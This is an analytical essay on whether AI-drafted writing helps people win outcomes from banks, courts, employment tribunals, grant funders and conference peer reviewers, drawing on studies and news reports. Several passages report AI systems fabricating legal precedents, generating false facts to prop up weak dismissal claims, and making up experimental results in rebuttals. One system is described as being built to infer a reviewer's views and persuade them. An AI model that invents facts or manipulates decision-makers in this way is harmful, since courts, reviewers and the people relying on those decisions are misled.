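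### Why good prose sways a bank more than a judge

AI-drafted complaints to banks won relief more often than others, but court complaints flagged as AI-written failed more often. Some of this contrast may come from the studies' methods, since Shin and colleagues tried to compare bank complaints with similar ones, while Cohen-Sasson did not adjust for the strength of the case. But the gaps point in opposite directions even before any adjustment.

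Since *Haines v. Kerner* in 1972, federal judges have had to read self-represented filings generously and often overlook technical defects, a duty that a bank's complaint handler doesn't have. A judge who does this properly has already given a clumsily written complaint most of the benefit that a rewrite would bring.

A complaint also has to pass legal tests that don't depend on how well it is written. Federal courts can generally hear a case only if it arises under federal law, or if the parties come from different states and are disputing more than $75,000. A tenant suing a landlord across town for a $400 deposit will usually fail this test. TechSpot retells a *New York Times* story about a Minnesota man whose handwritten complaint against his ex-wife, her lawyer and a judge was dismissed for lack of jurisdiction in less than a month. Three months later he returned with a neatly typed complaint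 and 50 more filings, using ChatGPT and Claude, but better drafting can't give a court jurisdiction it lacks.

The complaint must also pass a plausibility test, which requires enough facts to make the claim believable. A list of precedents doesn't count towards that. A chatbot can produce many citations, but it can't supply facts such as what the plaintiff's supervisor said unless the plaintiff thinks to mention them. This would explain how complaints could contain more citations and still fail early.

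The defendant's lawyer can ask the judge to dismiss the case and point out exactly what the complaint is missing. Lawyers usually do this before filing an answer, so a case that ended "before the answer" may well have ended because of that request. Judges also screen many self-represented complaints and dismiss the frivolous ones.

Finally, a bank can pay $70 to be rid of a complaint. In litigation, the defendant can also pay to end the dispute, but the judge can't. If polished writing affects litigation, the effect is most likely to appear in the defendant's decision about whether to settle, because a competent-looking complaint could mean a longer and more expensive fight. The small rise in settlements is consistent with this idea, but also with several others.

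Law360 Pulse describes two plaintiffs who sued without lawyers, with different results. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations about suing four universities that had rejected his son, and none would take the case. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI, and he has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer in Ohio, describes a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks AI helped to write. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed her case. Although he was on the other side, Tyminski believes she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

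Results are also mixed in employment suits. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* quotes an observer who has seen pleadings improve, but it also reports more than a dozen suits in which judges warned or punished plaintiffs over false precedents.

### How good is AI at legal argument?

Poor legal writing is becoming a less plausible explanation for AI's failure to win cases. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, asked 16 contract law professors to answer the sort of questions first-year students bring to office hours. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same 40 questions. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather give a student.

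Across 2,918 comparisons, some between the two AI systems, the AI answers beat the professors' answers about 75% of the time. Every professor preferred the AI answers on average. The professors marked 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. Longer answers tended to win, but length and style explained only part of the AI's advantage. The two systems date from the summer of 2025. Salinas and colleagues also used another language model as the judge, after checking it against the professors' choices, and newer systems such as Claude Opus 4.7 ranked higher than those two.

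The professors had about three minutes for each answer and were told not to do any research, so the answers were not their best work. Most were around 90 words long. The experiment shows that AI can explain contract law better than a hurried expert, and most self-represented plaintiffs have never had access to even that.

Writing a brief differs from answering a student's question. A tutor explains the law fairly and can admit that a question is open, while an advocate has to persuade a judge to take one side. The students' questions came with settled facts, but a litigant has to find the useful facts in a pile of emails and prove them. A brief also has to follow the court's rules, cite real authorities accurately and withstand a reply from an opposing lawyer looking for its weakest point. The professors were choosing what to give a student, whereas a judge has to decide a case.

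AI models do less well on tests of longer legal work. On a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, the best model met every requirement on about 25% of tasks in October 2026, up from 7% in May. Zhang and colleagues, whose employer publishes rival benchmarks, also cite a separate evaluation in which a model met about 83% of the individual requirements. These results can both be true of similar systems, because a model that meets each of eight independent requirements 83% of the time will meet all eight only 23% of the time. In litigation, one missed deadline or missing element can lose a case, so the lower figure may be the better guide to how unchecked work would fare.

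Evidence on real advocacy is mostly anecdotal. In July 2025 the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued at the US Supreme Court and had it answer the justices' actual questions. He concluded that it would make an above-average Supreme Court advocate. Lawfare's *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026) says that many of the answers sounded plausible but that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. In *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?* (2026), Moskovitz, an appellate lawyer with a professional interest in the question, grants that AI can produce well-researched and logically organised briefs but argues that experienced lawyers are still better at strategy and at anticipating how judges will react.

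In a proper test, AI and lawyers would each write a brief for the same side of a set of real disputes. Retired judges would then read one of the two briefs in each case, along with the same opposing brief. They should have to rule on the case, because a judge can admire a brief and still decide against it.

### State courts and employment tribunals

State and local courts handle more than 90% of civil cases in the US. Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect there because the fees are lower and the rules simpler. The state figures in Zhang and colleagues' paper don't show this effect, since small claims in California have not risen at all. But lawyers can't appear in that court and the complaint is a one-page form, so AI had little drafting to save. Companies can also use AI in state courts. Georgetown Law worries about debt collectors, who file in bulk and often win because the defendant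 never responds.

Employment tribunals are a better place to look for an entry effect, because a claim requires a written account, often from someone who has just lost a job. In the UK, new claims by individual workers rose by 39% in the year to March 2026, while claims by groups of workers fell by 40%, according to Thorntons' *Latest Employment Tribunal Statistics*. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal statistics quarterly October to December 2025* put individual claims at their highest level since 2012–13. Its *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* shows that individual claims have since dipped slightly but were still higher in spring 2026 than a year earlier.

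Unlike the US federal courts, the employment tribunals have not kept up with new claims. Harris reports in *Employment Tribunal Backlog Continues to Grow* that they received 50,000 individual claims in the year and closed only 26,000, leaving 64,000 waiting at the end of it. New employment rights can't explain much of the rise, because the Law Gazette notes that it came before the main change, which from January 2027 will let people claim unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years.

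The best sign of AI's influence is the rise in applications for interim relief, an order that an employer take a dismissed worker back or keep paying them until the case is over. The presidents of the employment tribunals, Barry Clarke and Susan Walker, say there used to be about 20 applications a year. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that the number has gone up more than 100-fold, which implies roughly 2,000 or more a year. The economy is unlikely to have caused such a rise in one little-known procedure, but chatbots could have, by mentioning it to everyone who asks about being sacked. Minutes of a tribunal user group from October 2025, described in Mondaq's *Employment tribunal claims are rising rapidly*, also attribute overly complex claims to AI, alongside a rise in whistleblowing and discrimination cases.

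Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, asked people whether they had used AI, which gives it data that the American studies lack. Between 40% and 50% of applicants in dismissal cases were using it to prepare their claims, according to early findings from the Commission reported in Shannon and Rothfield's *Drowning in dismissal claims* (2026). The Commission received just over 30,000 claims a year until 2023, according to Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission*, and 44,075 in the year to June 2025. It received almost as many in the ten months to the end of April 2026, according to The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’*.

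The Commission has also roughly calculated the share of dismissed workers who bring a claim. Dynamic Business reports that this share rose from 75.6% in the year to February 2024 to 84.4% the following year. It is close to a direct measure of entry because it allows for changes in the number of people losing their jobs. The increase alone would raise dismissal claims by about 12%, so it can explain only part of the growth.

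The Commission's president, Adam Hatcher, thinks access to justice improves when people learn from AI that they can claim and have 21 days to do so. He is less happy when AI generates false facts to support a weak claim, or makes a claim look stronger than it is when the person has not worked long enough to qualify for unfair dismissal. Such people can bring a "general protections" claim instead, and they now bring most of the general protections claims that involve dismissal. In iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, Hatcher says hopeless cases have become harder to identify quickly and dispose of.

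## Do grant applications written with AI win more funding?

AI may give applicants a small advantage at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Proposals to NIH won funding about four percentage points more often when their abstracts showed strong signs of AI use than when they showed weak ones. Researchers detected no difference at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other sciences. Both results come from past funding decisions, not an experiment, and nobody knows whether the reviewers were responding to the writing.

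### Reading the rejected proposals

Funders usually publish the abstracts of projects they support and keep rejected ones confidential, so outsiders normally can't compare the two. For *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) collected both funded and unfunded proposals from two large US research universities. The records cover 2021 to 2025 and include about 4,100 proposals to NIH and 1,600 to NSF. The team also analysed 131,000 public awards from the two agencies, which show what funded projects produced.

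To estimate AI involvement, the researchers used the mixture method that Liang and colleagues had applied to consumer complaints. For each agency, they took 6,000 abstracts from 2021, had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and expand it again, and compared the words in the two versions. Words like "delve" and "pivotal" were more common in the rewritten NIH abstracts, while words like "work" and "increase" were more common in the originals. The score α is the share of an abstract's sentences that a model seems to have modified.

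The average score rose sharply from 2023 at both agencies. Individual scores clustered near zero and at around 10% to 15%, which is equivalent to about two sentences in a 15-sentence abstract. Some applicants apparently avoid AI almost entirely, while others use it for a noticeable part of the text.

The score is imprecise for any single proposal because a few words in an abstract can change it a lot, though restricting the analysis to longer abstracts gave similar results. It also covers only the abstract. A researcher who drafted the rest of the proposal with a chatbot but wrote the abstract by hand would score near zero, as would one who used AI only to come up with the idea. Since July 2025, NIH applicants have also had a reason to hide their AI use, because the agency does not accept applications "substantially developed by AI" as original work.

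### How solid is the four-point difference?

In their main analysis, Qian and colleagues compared proposals by the same researcher. The table converts their estimates into the change in the funding rate when α is 20 percentage points higher, roughly the gap between low and high AI involvement at NIH. All three comparisons adjust for the amount of money requested.

| Comparison | NIH, points (95% interval) | NSF, points (95% interval) |
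| --- | --- | --- |
| All proposals | 0.8 (−1.5 to 3.0) | 0.6 (−2.0 to 3.3) |
| Same year and field | 1.2 (−1.1 to 3.5) | −0.2 (−3.0 to 2.7) |
| Same year, field and researcher | 3.8 (1.9 to 5.8) | 0.5 (−3.2 to 4.1) |

The NIH advantage is clear only in the last row. Heavier users of AI did not do much better than other applicants, but the same researcher did better with proposals that showed more signs of AI. AI may have appealed most to people who would otherwise have won less often, a form of negative selection that Shin and colleagues suspected among bank customers. The result may also depend on how the researchers set up the comparison.

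The interval in the last row is probably too narrow. That analysis counts a proposal once for each of its investigators and fields, which raises the number of NIH observations from 1,783 to 5,632. A single grant won by four colleagues, for example, appears in the data as four successes. The calculation adjusts for similarities among one person's proposals but not for the same proposal appearing under several names.

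The evidence that the agencies differ is weaker still, and there may be no real difference. The NSF sample is small, and its confidence interval includes the NIH estimate. Based on the published standard errors, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

### Closer to last year's winners

Qian and colleagues also tested whether AI-heavy proposals contained more conventional ideas. They used a language model trained on scientific papers to turn each abstract into a list of numbers, so that abstracts on similar subjects had similar lists. They then measured each abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the abstracts within each year. An abstract's rank is its "semantic distinctiveness". An abstract at the 90th percentile is further from the previous year's awards than 90% of the other abstracts from its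 year.

Awards with high AI involvement ranked lower in distinctiveness than those with low involvement, by about five percentile points at NSF and four at NIH. The confidential proposals showed the same tendency. AI's prose style does not seem to explain the difference, because rewriting the 2021 abstracts with GPT-3.5 barely changed their distinctiveness.

The ideas themselves were therefore probably closer to recent work, but AI may not be the reason. Researchers might let a chatbot write up a routine project and take more care over an unusual one. If AI were drawing researchers away from their own interests and towards whatever the agency had just funded, AI-heavy proposals might also be expected to be further from their own earlier ones, but they weren't.

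Even if AI makes individual proposals more conventional, percentile ranks can't show that the whole pool is narrowing, because the average rank is about 50 every year. The raw distances would have to shrink over time, after allowing for changes in what the agencies want to fund. The Times Higher Education headline *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) therefore goes further than the evidence. The worry is still reasonable, because applicants gain from resembling past winners if reviewers favor that, but the public loses if nobody proposes anything strange.

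The results for publications are similar and also tentative. NIH projects with high AI involvement produced about 5% more papers in their first year or two than those with low involvement, but there was no clear increase in papers among the 5% most cited in their field. At NSF, AI involvement had no clear link with the number of papers or the number of highly cited ones. Only about a fifth of the NIH investigators had more than one award in the data, so the comparison of researchers with themselves covers only a minority of them. The papers were also very new, so important ones may not have had time to collect citations.

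### Better prose, safer ideas or something else?

Comparing researchers with themselves rules out the possibility that the NIH result arose simply because AI users are more talented or better known, but the same researcher's circumstances can still change. Suppose NIH rejects a biologist's proposal in 2023. She revises it in 2024 using the reviewers' comments and a year of new data, and by then she has started using ChatGPT. Resubmissions to NIH tend to do better than first attempts anyway, so her success would look like a benefit of AI. Adjusting for the year accounts for the general rise in AI use, but not for this pattern within one person's work.

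Better prose could have helped the AI-heavy applications, though their abstracts were not easier to read and had longer words and sentences by a standard readability formula. The abstracts may have sounded more expert or more exciting, and earlier studies linked promotional language to winning grants. Qian and colleagues removed 139 promotional words from their detector and got almost the same scores, so the detector picks up more than hype, but reviewers could still have been responding to the hype.

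Safer ideas could also explain the NIH advantage. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian speculates that NIH reviewers may prefer incremental projects that are sure to produce papers, and that AI helps proposals fit that preference. AI-heavy proposals were more similar to recent awards at both agencies, so this explanation works only if the two sets of reviewers want different things. Researchers could test it by comparing equally distinctive proposals to see whether the NIH advantage shrinks.

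The agencies also fund different subjects, so the team checked biomedical and clinical awards from NIH, NSF and the Department of Defense separately. Higher AI involvement was still associated with more papers at NIH and fewer at NSF, so the mix of broad fields can't fully explain the difference in publications. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) reports that the difference in funding also held up in biomedicine. But the paper's biomedical comparison covers only publications from grants that were funded, so it can't rule out any explanation for the difference in success rates.

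Without random assignment, we can't tell whether the four points come from the prose, the project or the resubmission. An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could take a set of finished proposals, have a chatbot improve the writing without changing the science, and randomly assign reviewers to one version or the other. Any difference in scores would come from the writing. A third version, in which the chatbot could also suggest changes to the project, would show how much those changes affect scores.

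The advantage might also be smaller today. A slightly better reviewer score matters most when a funder pays for every proposal above a fixed cutoff, and NIH has been moving away from such cutoffs. Since January 2026, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), NIH has weighed reviewers' opinions against health priorities, the balance of its portfolio and other considerations. The study's proposals all date from before or around the time of that change.

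### Answering the reviewers

Applicants often get a chance to answer criticism of their proposals. A researcher whose proposal fails at NIH can usually resubmit it once, with a one-page introduction that responds to the criticisms. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, lets applicants to many of its schemes reply to the reviewers before the panel ranks the proposals.

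The reply to reviewers resembles an insurance appeal more than the original application does, because the objections are already in writing. A chatbot can check that the applicant has answered each one, cut an angry paragraph and keep the text within the page limit. It may also find a reference or suggest a better statistical test, which would improve the substance of the proposal as well as the writing. But good writing won't help much if a reviewer asked for pilot data.

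Qian and colleagues' results don't show whether AI helps applicants reply to reviewers, because they analysed abstracts, not replies. Many funders have reviewers' scores from before the reply and the panel's ranking from after it, so they could check whether proposals with AI-drafted replies moved up more often than others with similar scores. Applicants with strong answers might choose to write them themselves, though, which would bias the comparison. Offering a drafting tool to a random half of applicants would give a more reliable answer.

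### Record applications for limited money

Grant applications have risen fast since ChatGPT's release. *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, from the Research on Research Institute, reports that applications to 12 funders in six countries grew by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The institute's researchers think AI played a significant part but allow for other causes.

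Those figures imply a rise of about 34% in 2025 alone. AI could have caused a delayed jump, because the tools improved and people took time to adopt them. But in 2025 the US also cut science funding, and Europe began recruiting researchers who might otherwise have gone to the US.

The Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, which the EU gives to postdoctoral researchers, show how hard it is to separate AI's effect on application numbers from other causes. Applications rose from 10,360 in 2024 to 17,066 in 2025 (European Commission, *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals*, 2025) and 21,627 in 2026 (European Commission, *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications*, 2026). Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* says the 2025 surge was likely due to US research cuts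 and the EU's recruitment drive, but that nobody can be sure.

The range of RoRI's results suggests that AI isn't the only cause of the rise in applications. Applications for these fellowships rose by 142% between 2022 and 2025, compared with 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships, though applicants to both could use the same chatbots. AI may help people more if English is not their first language, but that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

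The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research, received 7,710 applications for its early-career Starting Grants in the latest round, up 60% from 4,807. A rule change, rather than AI, could explain the whole increase. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) notes that the ERC had just opened the scheme to people up to ten years past their PhD. Previously, applicants had to be two to seven years past it. Doubling the window from five years to ten could in principle double the number of applicants.

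The rule change alone probably doesn't explain the 60% rise in applications for ERC Starting Grants, because applications had already risen by 22% the year before under the old rule, according to UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition* (2026). The ERC's president, Maria Leptin, has pointed out that language models let applicants write and format proposals much faster. But applications for the ERC's Advanced Grants, which are for established researchers with the same tools, rose by only 3.9% in 2026, after a rise of about 31% the year before (ERC, 2026). If AI were the main cause of the growth, it would be odd for one scheme to level off while the other grew so much.

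Budget cuts explain part of the fall in ERC success rates, but much less than the increase in applications does. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) reports that the Starting Grant budget fell from €705 million to €594 million, and the number of grants from 421 to 373. If the number of applications had stayed the same as the previous year, that cut would have lowered the success rate from 8.8% to 7.8%. The additional applications bring it down to 4.8%.

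| Funding | Earlier success rate | Later success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships | 9.6% (2025) | about 7.4% expected (2026) |
| ERC Starting Grants | 8.8% (2026 round) | about 4.8% expected (2027 round) |
| UKRI grants | 36% (2017–18) | 19% (2024–25) |

The figure for the 2026 fellowships assumes 1,600 awards. The final figure should be slightly higher because the EU added money in October in response to demand.

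UKRI's success rate began falling long before ChatGPT was released. Applications almost doubled between 2017–18 and 2024–25, as Naddaf (2025) reported in *Nature*, but ChatGPT was available for only the last two or so years of that period. UKRI now lists AI alongside high demand among its reasons for changing how it assesses proposals.

Whatever brings in the extra grant applicants, they mostly compete for the same awards, whereas more appeals against insurers can mean that more patients get their treatment. The fellowships had about 11 applicants per award in 2025 and will have 13 or 14 in 2026 at the planned number of awards. Each applicant has to write a proposal, and experts have to read it. Rejected applicants can then use AI to adapt their proposals for another funder in an afternoon, so low success rates at one funder may increase applications at others.

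## Can a rebuttal written with AI change a peer reviewer's mind?

A rebuttal written with AI can probably change a reviewer's mind, but nobody seems to have measured how often. At the conference with the best records, at least three-quarters of reviewers' scores stay the same whatever the authors write back, and the changes can be predicted fairly well from the first reviews. AI may help authors more by running the experiments reviewers ask for than by improving the reply's prose.

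### After the first reviews

In machine learning, a paper at a leading conference counts for at least as much as one in a leading journal. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews and the authors' replies, even for papers it rejects, which is why much of the research on rebuttals uses its data.

Three to five reviewers read each ICLR paper. They list its strengths and weaknesses, ask questions and give it an overall rating. In 2024 and 2025 they could choose 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, with 5 and 6 as the borderline scores.

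For its 2027 conference, ICLR planned to release reviews on 29 October 2026 and gave authors until 11 November to reply and upload a revised paper. Reviewers can answer the authors and change their scores. They then have three weeks to discuss the paper privately with its area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews.

### Most scores don't move

Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, compared scores when the reviews came out with the final scores. 17% of scores rose in 2024 and 23% in 2025, while 1% fell in each year.

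A higher score often isn't enough for acceptance. In 2025, 44% of papers whose average score rose were still not accepted. Suppose four reviewers give a paper 5, 5, 6 and 6. If the rebuttal persuades one of them to go from 5 to 6, the average rises from 5.5 to 5.75, still below the 6.26 average for papers accepted as posters, the ordinary form of acceptance.

Rebuttals matter most for papers near the acceptance threshold. ICLR accepted just over 30% of papers in those years, and almost a fifth of the papers in the top 30% by average score before the rebuttals had dropped out of it afterwards. Area chairs don't decide by average score alone, so this is only a rough guide to how many decisions changed.

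Some of the score changes can't have come from rebuttals. Many scores changed within an hour of the reviews' release, mostly upwards, when the authors had hardly had time to write anything. Those reviewers were probably responding to the other reviews. In Kargaran and colleagues' statistical model, the best predictors of a change were the reviewer's own first score and the average of the other reviewers' scores. Reviewers who first gave a low score to a paper that others rated highly were the most likely to raise it.

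Earlier research found even smaller effects. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) studied a 2018 computational linguistics conference and concluded that rebuttals had a marginal influence on final scores, mostly for borderline papers. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) cites figures showing that about 13% of scores changed at that conference, which probably affected the decision on only 6.6% of papers. Scores may move more at ICLR because authors can revise the paper as well as reply.

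A rebuttal can persuade an area chair even if no reviewer changes a score. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors and reviewers. ICLR reset every score to its value before the rebuttals and asked new area chairs to work out how each discussion would have ended. Acceptances followed the reviewers' opinions in much the same way as in earlier years. The rebuttals may still have mattered, because the new area chairs had to interpret the earlier discussions.

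### How much the exchange explains

In *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the rebuttal's effect on scores from the effect of everything before it. They used about 73,000 cases from ICLR 2024 and 2025, each with one reviewer's score before and after the rebuttal. They removed the score from each review and had a language model guess it from the text.

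When a review's text read as harsher than its score, only 8.3% of scores later rose, compared with 31.9% when the text read as kinder. A reviewer who praises a paper but gives it a 5 seems fairly easy to persuade, and authors can see this mismatch before they write their rebuttal.

Louis and colleagues then tried to predict which scores would rise, using 6,705 cases with a real exchange between authors and reviewer. They measured accuracy by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen score that rose as more likely to rise than one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Information from the initial reviews gave 0.747, and adding the exchange raised this to 0.804. The exchange includes the reviewer's replies, so some of that gain may come from reviewers hinting at their decisions.

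The small gain in prediction suggests that differences between rebuttals matter less than the reviewers' initial opinions. It doesn't prove that rebuttals have a small effect. If every author wrote an equally good rebuttal, the text wouldn't improve the prediction, even if every rebuttal had persuaded a reviewer.

Louis and colleagues tested 44 features of the exchanges, and 23 held up with a different model and a different year of data. Most of those 23 were ways for a rebuttal to fail. Kargaran and colleagues similarly found that vague or evasive replies tended to leave scores unchanged, while clarifications backed by evidence were associated with increases. These are only correlations. Bare agreement or disagreement was also associated with increases, and for agreement this may be because authors can agree in one line when a criticism is easy to fix.

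### The room left for AI drafting

None of these studies measured AI drafting, so its likely effect has to be inferred. A chatbot should help most with borderline papers whose authors would otherwise have written a bad rebuttal. It can tidy the reply, as it can for a grant applicant, and point to the page where the paper already gives the answer. It should help much less with authors who would have written a good rebuttal anyway. When authors have no good answer to a criticism, it may produce the kind of vague defence that leaves scores unchanged.

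About 30% of scores rose in the 2025 reviews that authors responded to. If AI drafting increased that to 33%, a paper with four reviewers would gain 0.12 raised scores on average, or about one for every eight papers. Many of the papers that gained one would still be too far from the acceptance threshold for it to change the decision.

The total gain would be smaller still, because a conference accepts a fairly steady share of papers. If everyone's rebuttals improve equally, scores rise, but so does the score needed for acceptance. *AgentReview* (2024) offers this as one explanation for why removing the rebuttal stage barely changed the decisions in its simulation. Language models played every role, so the result is weak evidence about human reviewers, but the explanation would apply to them too.

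Good prose is less likely to help in a rebuttal to a peer reviewer than in a complaint to a bank. The employee who opens a complaint usually has no opinion of it yet, but a reviewer has already criticised the paper in writing and given it a score that the other reviewers can see. The reviewer also knows the subject and can check the rebuttal against the paper.

### Who is using AI, and does it work?

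Nobody seems to have published a count of AI-written rebuttals, and the nearest figures are for reviews and papers. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites an estimate that AI generated over 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, ran the detector Pangram on 969 position papers, which argue for a point of view, and 28.2% showed signs of AI throughout. The same detector had flagged only 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026. Authors who let AI draft a paper probably also use it for a rebuttal due within days.

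The rise in successful rebuttals between 2024 and 2025 might look like an effect of AI. But reviewers also became more active, taking part in the discussion of 51% of reviews, up from 40%. If active and inactive reviewers had each been as likely to raise a score as in 2024, this change alone would have lifted the share of raised scores from 17% to almost 21%. That leaves about 2.5 percentage points for everything else, including AI. (Better rebuttals may have drawn some reviewers into the discussion, in which case the calculation gives them too little credit.)

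There is no direct evidence on whether AI-written rebuttals change human reviewers' scores. Studies of papers give some reason for caution. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that papers written with AI help get lower scores on average, though this may be because people with weaker papers use more AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites a finding that human reviewers give lower scores to weak papers, but not strong ones, when a detector finds AI text in them. Reviewers might likewise resent AI prose in a rebuttal only if the rebuttal doesn't answer their questions.

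*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) counts 159,775 author comments on ICLR 2026 submissions. A researcher could easily estimate how many were drafted with AI by running a detector on them, after calibrating it on rebuttals from before ChatGPT. To measure the effect on scores, a conference could offer a drafting tool to a random half of authors. This looks practical, because ICML, another big machine-learning conference, has already randomised the rules for reviewers' own use of AI, as *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes. The trial would overstate the benefit of giving everyone the tool, though, because some authors who had it would take places from authors who didn't.

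### Systems that write rebuttals

A chatbot that writes a rebuttal in one go tends to miss criticisms and invent results, so researchers have built systems that work in steps.

*Paper2Rebuttal* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RebuttalAgent. It condenses the submitted paper into a searchable summary and breaks the reviews into separate criticisms. For each criticism, it retrieves the relevant passages from the paper and, if necessary, looks for other research. It then proposes a plan for the authors to correct, and writes the reply from the corrected plan. If a reviewer has asked for a new experiment, the system lists it as a task and leaves a placeholder for the result.

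Ma and colleagues had a language model score the replies from 0 to 5 on relevance, argument and communication. Their system scored higher than ordinary chatbots on a test drawn from 20 ICLR papers.

*Dancing in Chains* (2026) describes a different system, also called RebuttalAgent, that concentrates on persuasion. It infers what the reviewer is thinking, picks a strategy for changing the reviewer's mind and writes a reply based on that strategy. It scored an average of 18.3% higher than its underlying model on automated measures. Its developers report that it also beat leading commercial models when people judged the replies.

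*DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)* (2026) splits up the review, finds evidence in the paper, chooses a line of argument and writes the reply. A survey of AI research tools, *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), reports that DRPG's planning accuracy is above 98% and that its rebuttals are better than the average human rebuttal, even with a small model.

*Defend* (2026) gives the author more control. Its system drafts a reply to each part of a review. If the author rejects a draft, the system predicts whether that part of the review is mistaken. If so, it suggests what kind of error the reviewer made, and if the criticism is fair, it suggests what to do about it. The author can correct each of these predictions before the system redrafts the reply.

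These results measure the quality of the drafts. Unlike a reviewer, the people and models who judged the replies hadn't already given the paper a 5 and didn't have to admit they were wrong. It would be useful to check whether the AI judges give higher marks to rebuttals that satisfied real reviewers. Ma and colleagues have the data to do this, from about 9,300 ICLR exchanges in which the reviewer later made clear whether the reply had resolved the concerns.

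### Running the missing experiment

Reviewers at ICLR often complain about weak comparisons with existing methods, too few datasets or missing ablations (tests that remove one part of a system to see whether it matters). Fixing these problems takes new experiments rather than better prose. AI agents can now write the code, run it and tabulate the results within the rebuttal period, as long as the authors have enough computing power and the experiment doesn't take weeks. Authors who would once have promised an experiment for the final version can now include its results in the rebuttal.

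If the reviewer then raises the score because of the result, that is a substance effect, since the paper now has evidence it lacked before.

There is some evidence that AI feedback leads authors to make substantial revisions before they submit. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google tool that gave ICML authors private feedback on their drafts. Among survey respondents with experimental results, 31% said the feedback had prompted them to run new experiments. Among those with theoretical results, 35.4% said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. People who found the tool useful may have been more likely to answer, and Google helped to write the announcement. Still, authors who can act on AI criticism before the deadline can presumably do the same with reviewers' criticism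 afterwards.

The value of a new experiment also depends on the conference's rules. ICLR gives authors an extra page for new results and lets them upload a revised paper. NeurIPS allows new results in the reply but not a revised paper, and tells reviewers to base their recommendations on the original submission.

Easier experiments also make it easier to mislead reviewers. An agent could run twenty comparisons overnight, and the authors could report only the three that came out well. Unlike the jury in Froeb and Kobayashi's coin-flip model, reviewers have no opposing side to show them the unfavourable results, and a reviewer with several papers is unlikely to rerun the code. AI can also make up results. Ma and colleagues warn that models trained on old rebuttals often fabricate experiments, because they learn to imitate results from other papers.

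### Who has to read the replies?

Authors posted an average of about eight comments per submission at ICLR 2026. AI makes it easy to write longer comments, and reviewers have to read them while discussing several papers at once.

NeurIPS lets authors write up to 10,000 characters in response to each review, and asks reviewers to read every response for the papers they are assigned. A reviewer with five papers, each with four reviews, could therefore have to read 200,000 characters, or around 33,000 words, before any further discussion. NeurIPS set aside one week for that discussion in 2026. Few authors needed all 10,000 characters when they had to write every word themselves, but a chatbot can produce that much in a minute.

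The other conferences set different limits.

| Conference | Length of replies | Form of the exchange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR 2027 | Word limit for each comment, but no limit on the number | Two weeks of open discussion |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 10,000 characters for each review | Five days to write a reply, then a week of discussion |
| ICML 2026 | 5,000 characters in each round | Reply, reviewer's follow-up, authors' follow-up |
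| CoRL 2026 | One page in total | One reply to all the reviewers |

CoRL, a robotics conference, has the strictest limit. According to CoRL's *New this year*, the rebuttal must fit on one page, including any references, and authors can't answer reviewers individually or update the paper. This protects reviewers from having to read too much text and forces authors to choose their best points, but it also leaves little room for substance, such as a new table of results.

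ICLR also protects its reviewers by letting them ignore revisions that differ too much from the original paper. If an author has an agent rewrite half the paper in a week, reviewers may not read the new half.

NeurIPS has also tried to make replies more relevant. Its *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes a pilot in which area chairs write a first summary of the reviews before authors respond, so authors know which concerns matter most. This could help a tired reviewer more than a length limit would, because a chatbot given fifteen criticisms with no indication of their importance will tend to answer all fifteen at length.

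## What happens when the decision-maker uses AI too?

Good writing still helps when the reader is an AI model. AI judges side with the better advocate more often than chance on hard legal questions, and AI reviewers change a paper's score when someone describes the same results more boldly. But when the law gives a fairly clear answer, the best models have followed it more consistently than human judges, so advocates presumably have less room to change the result.

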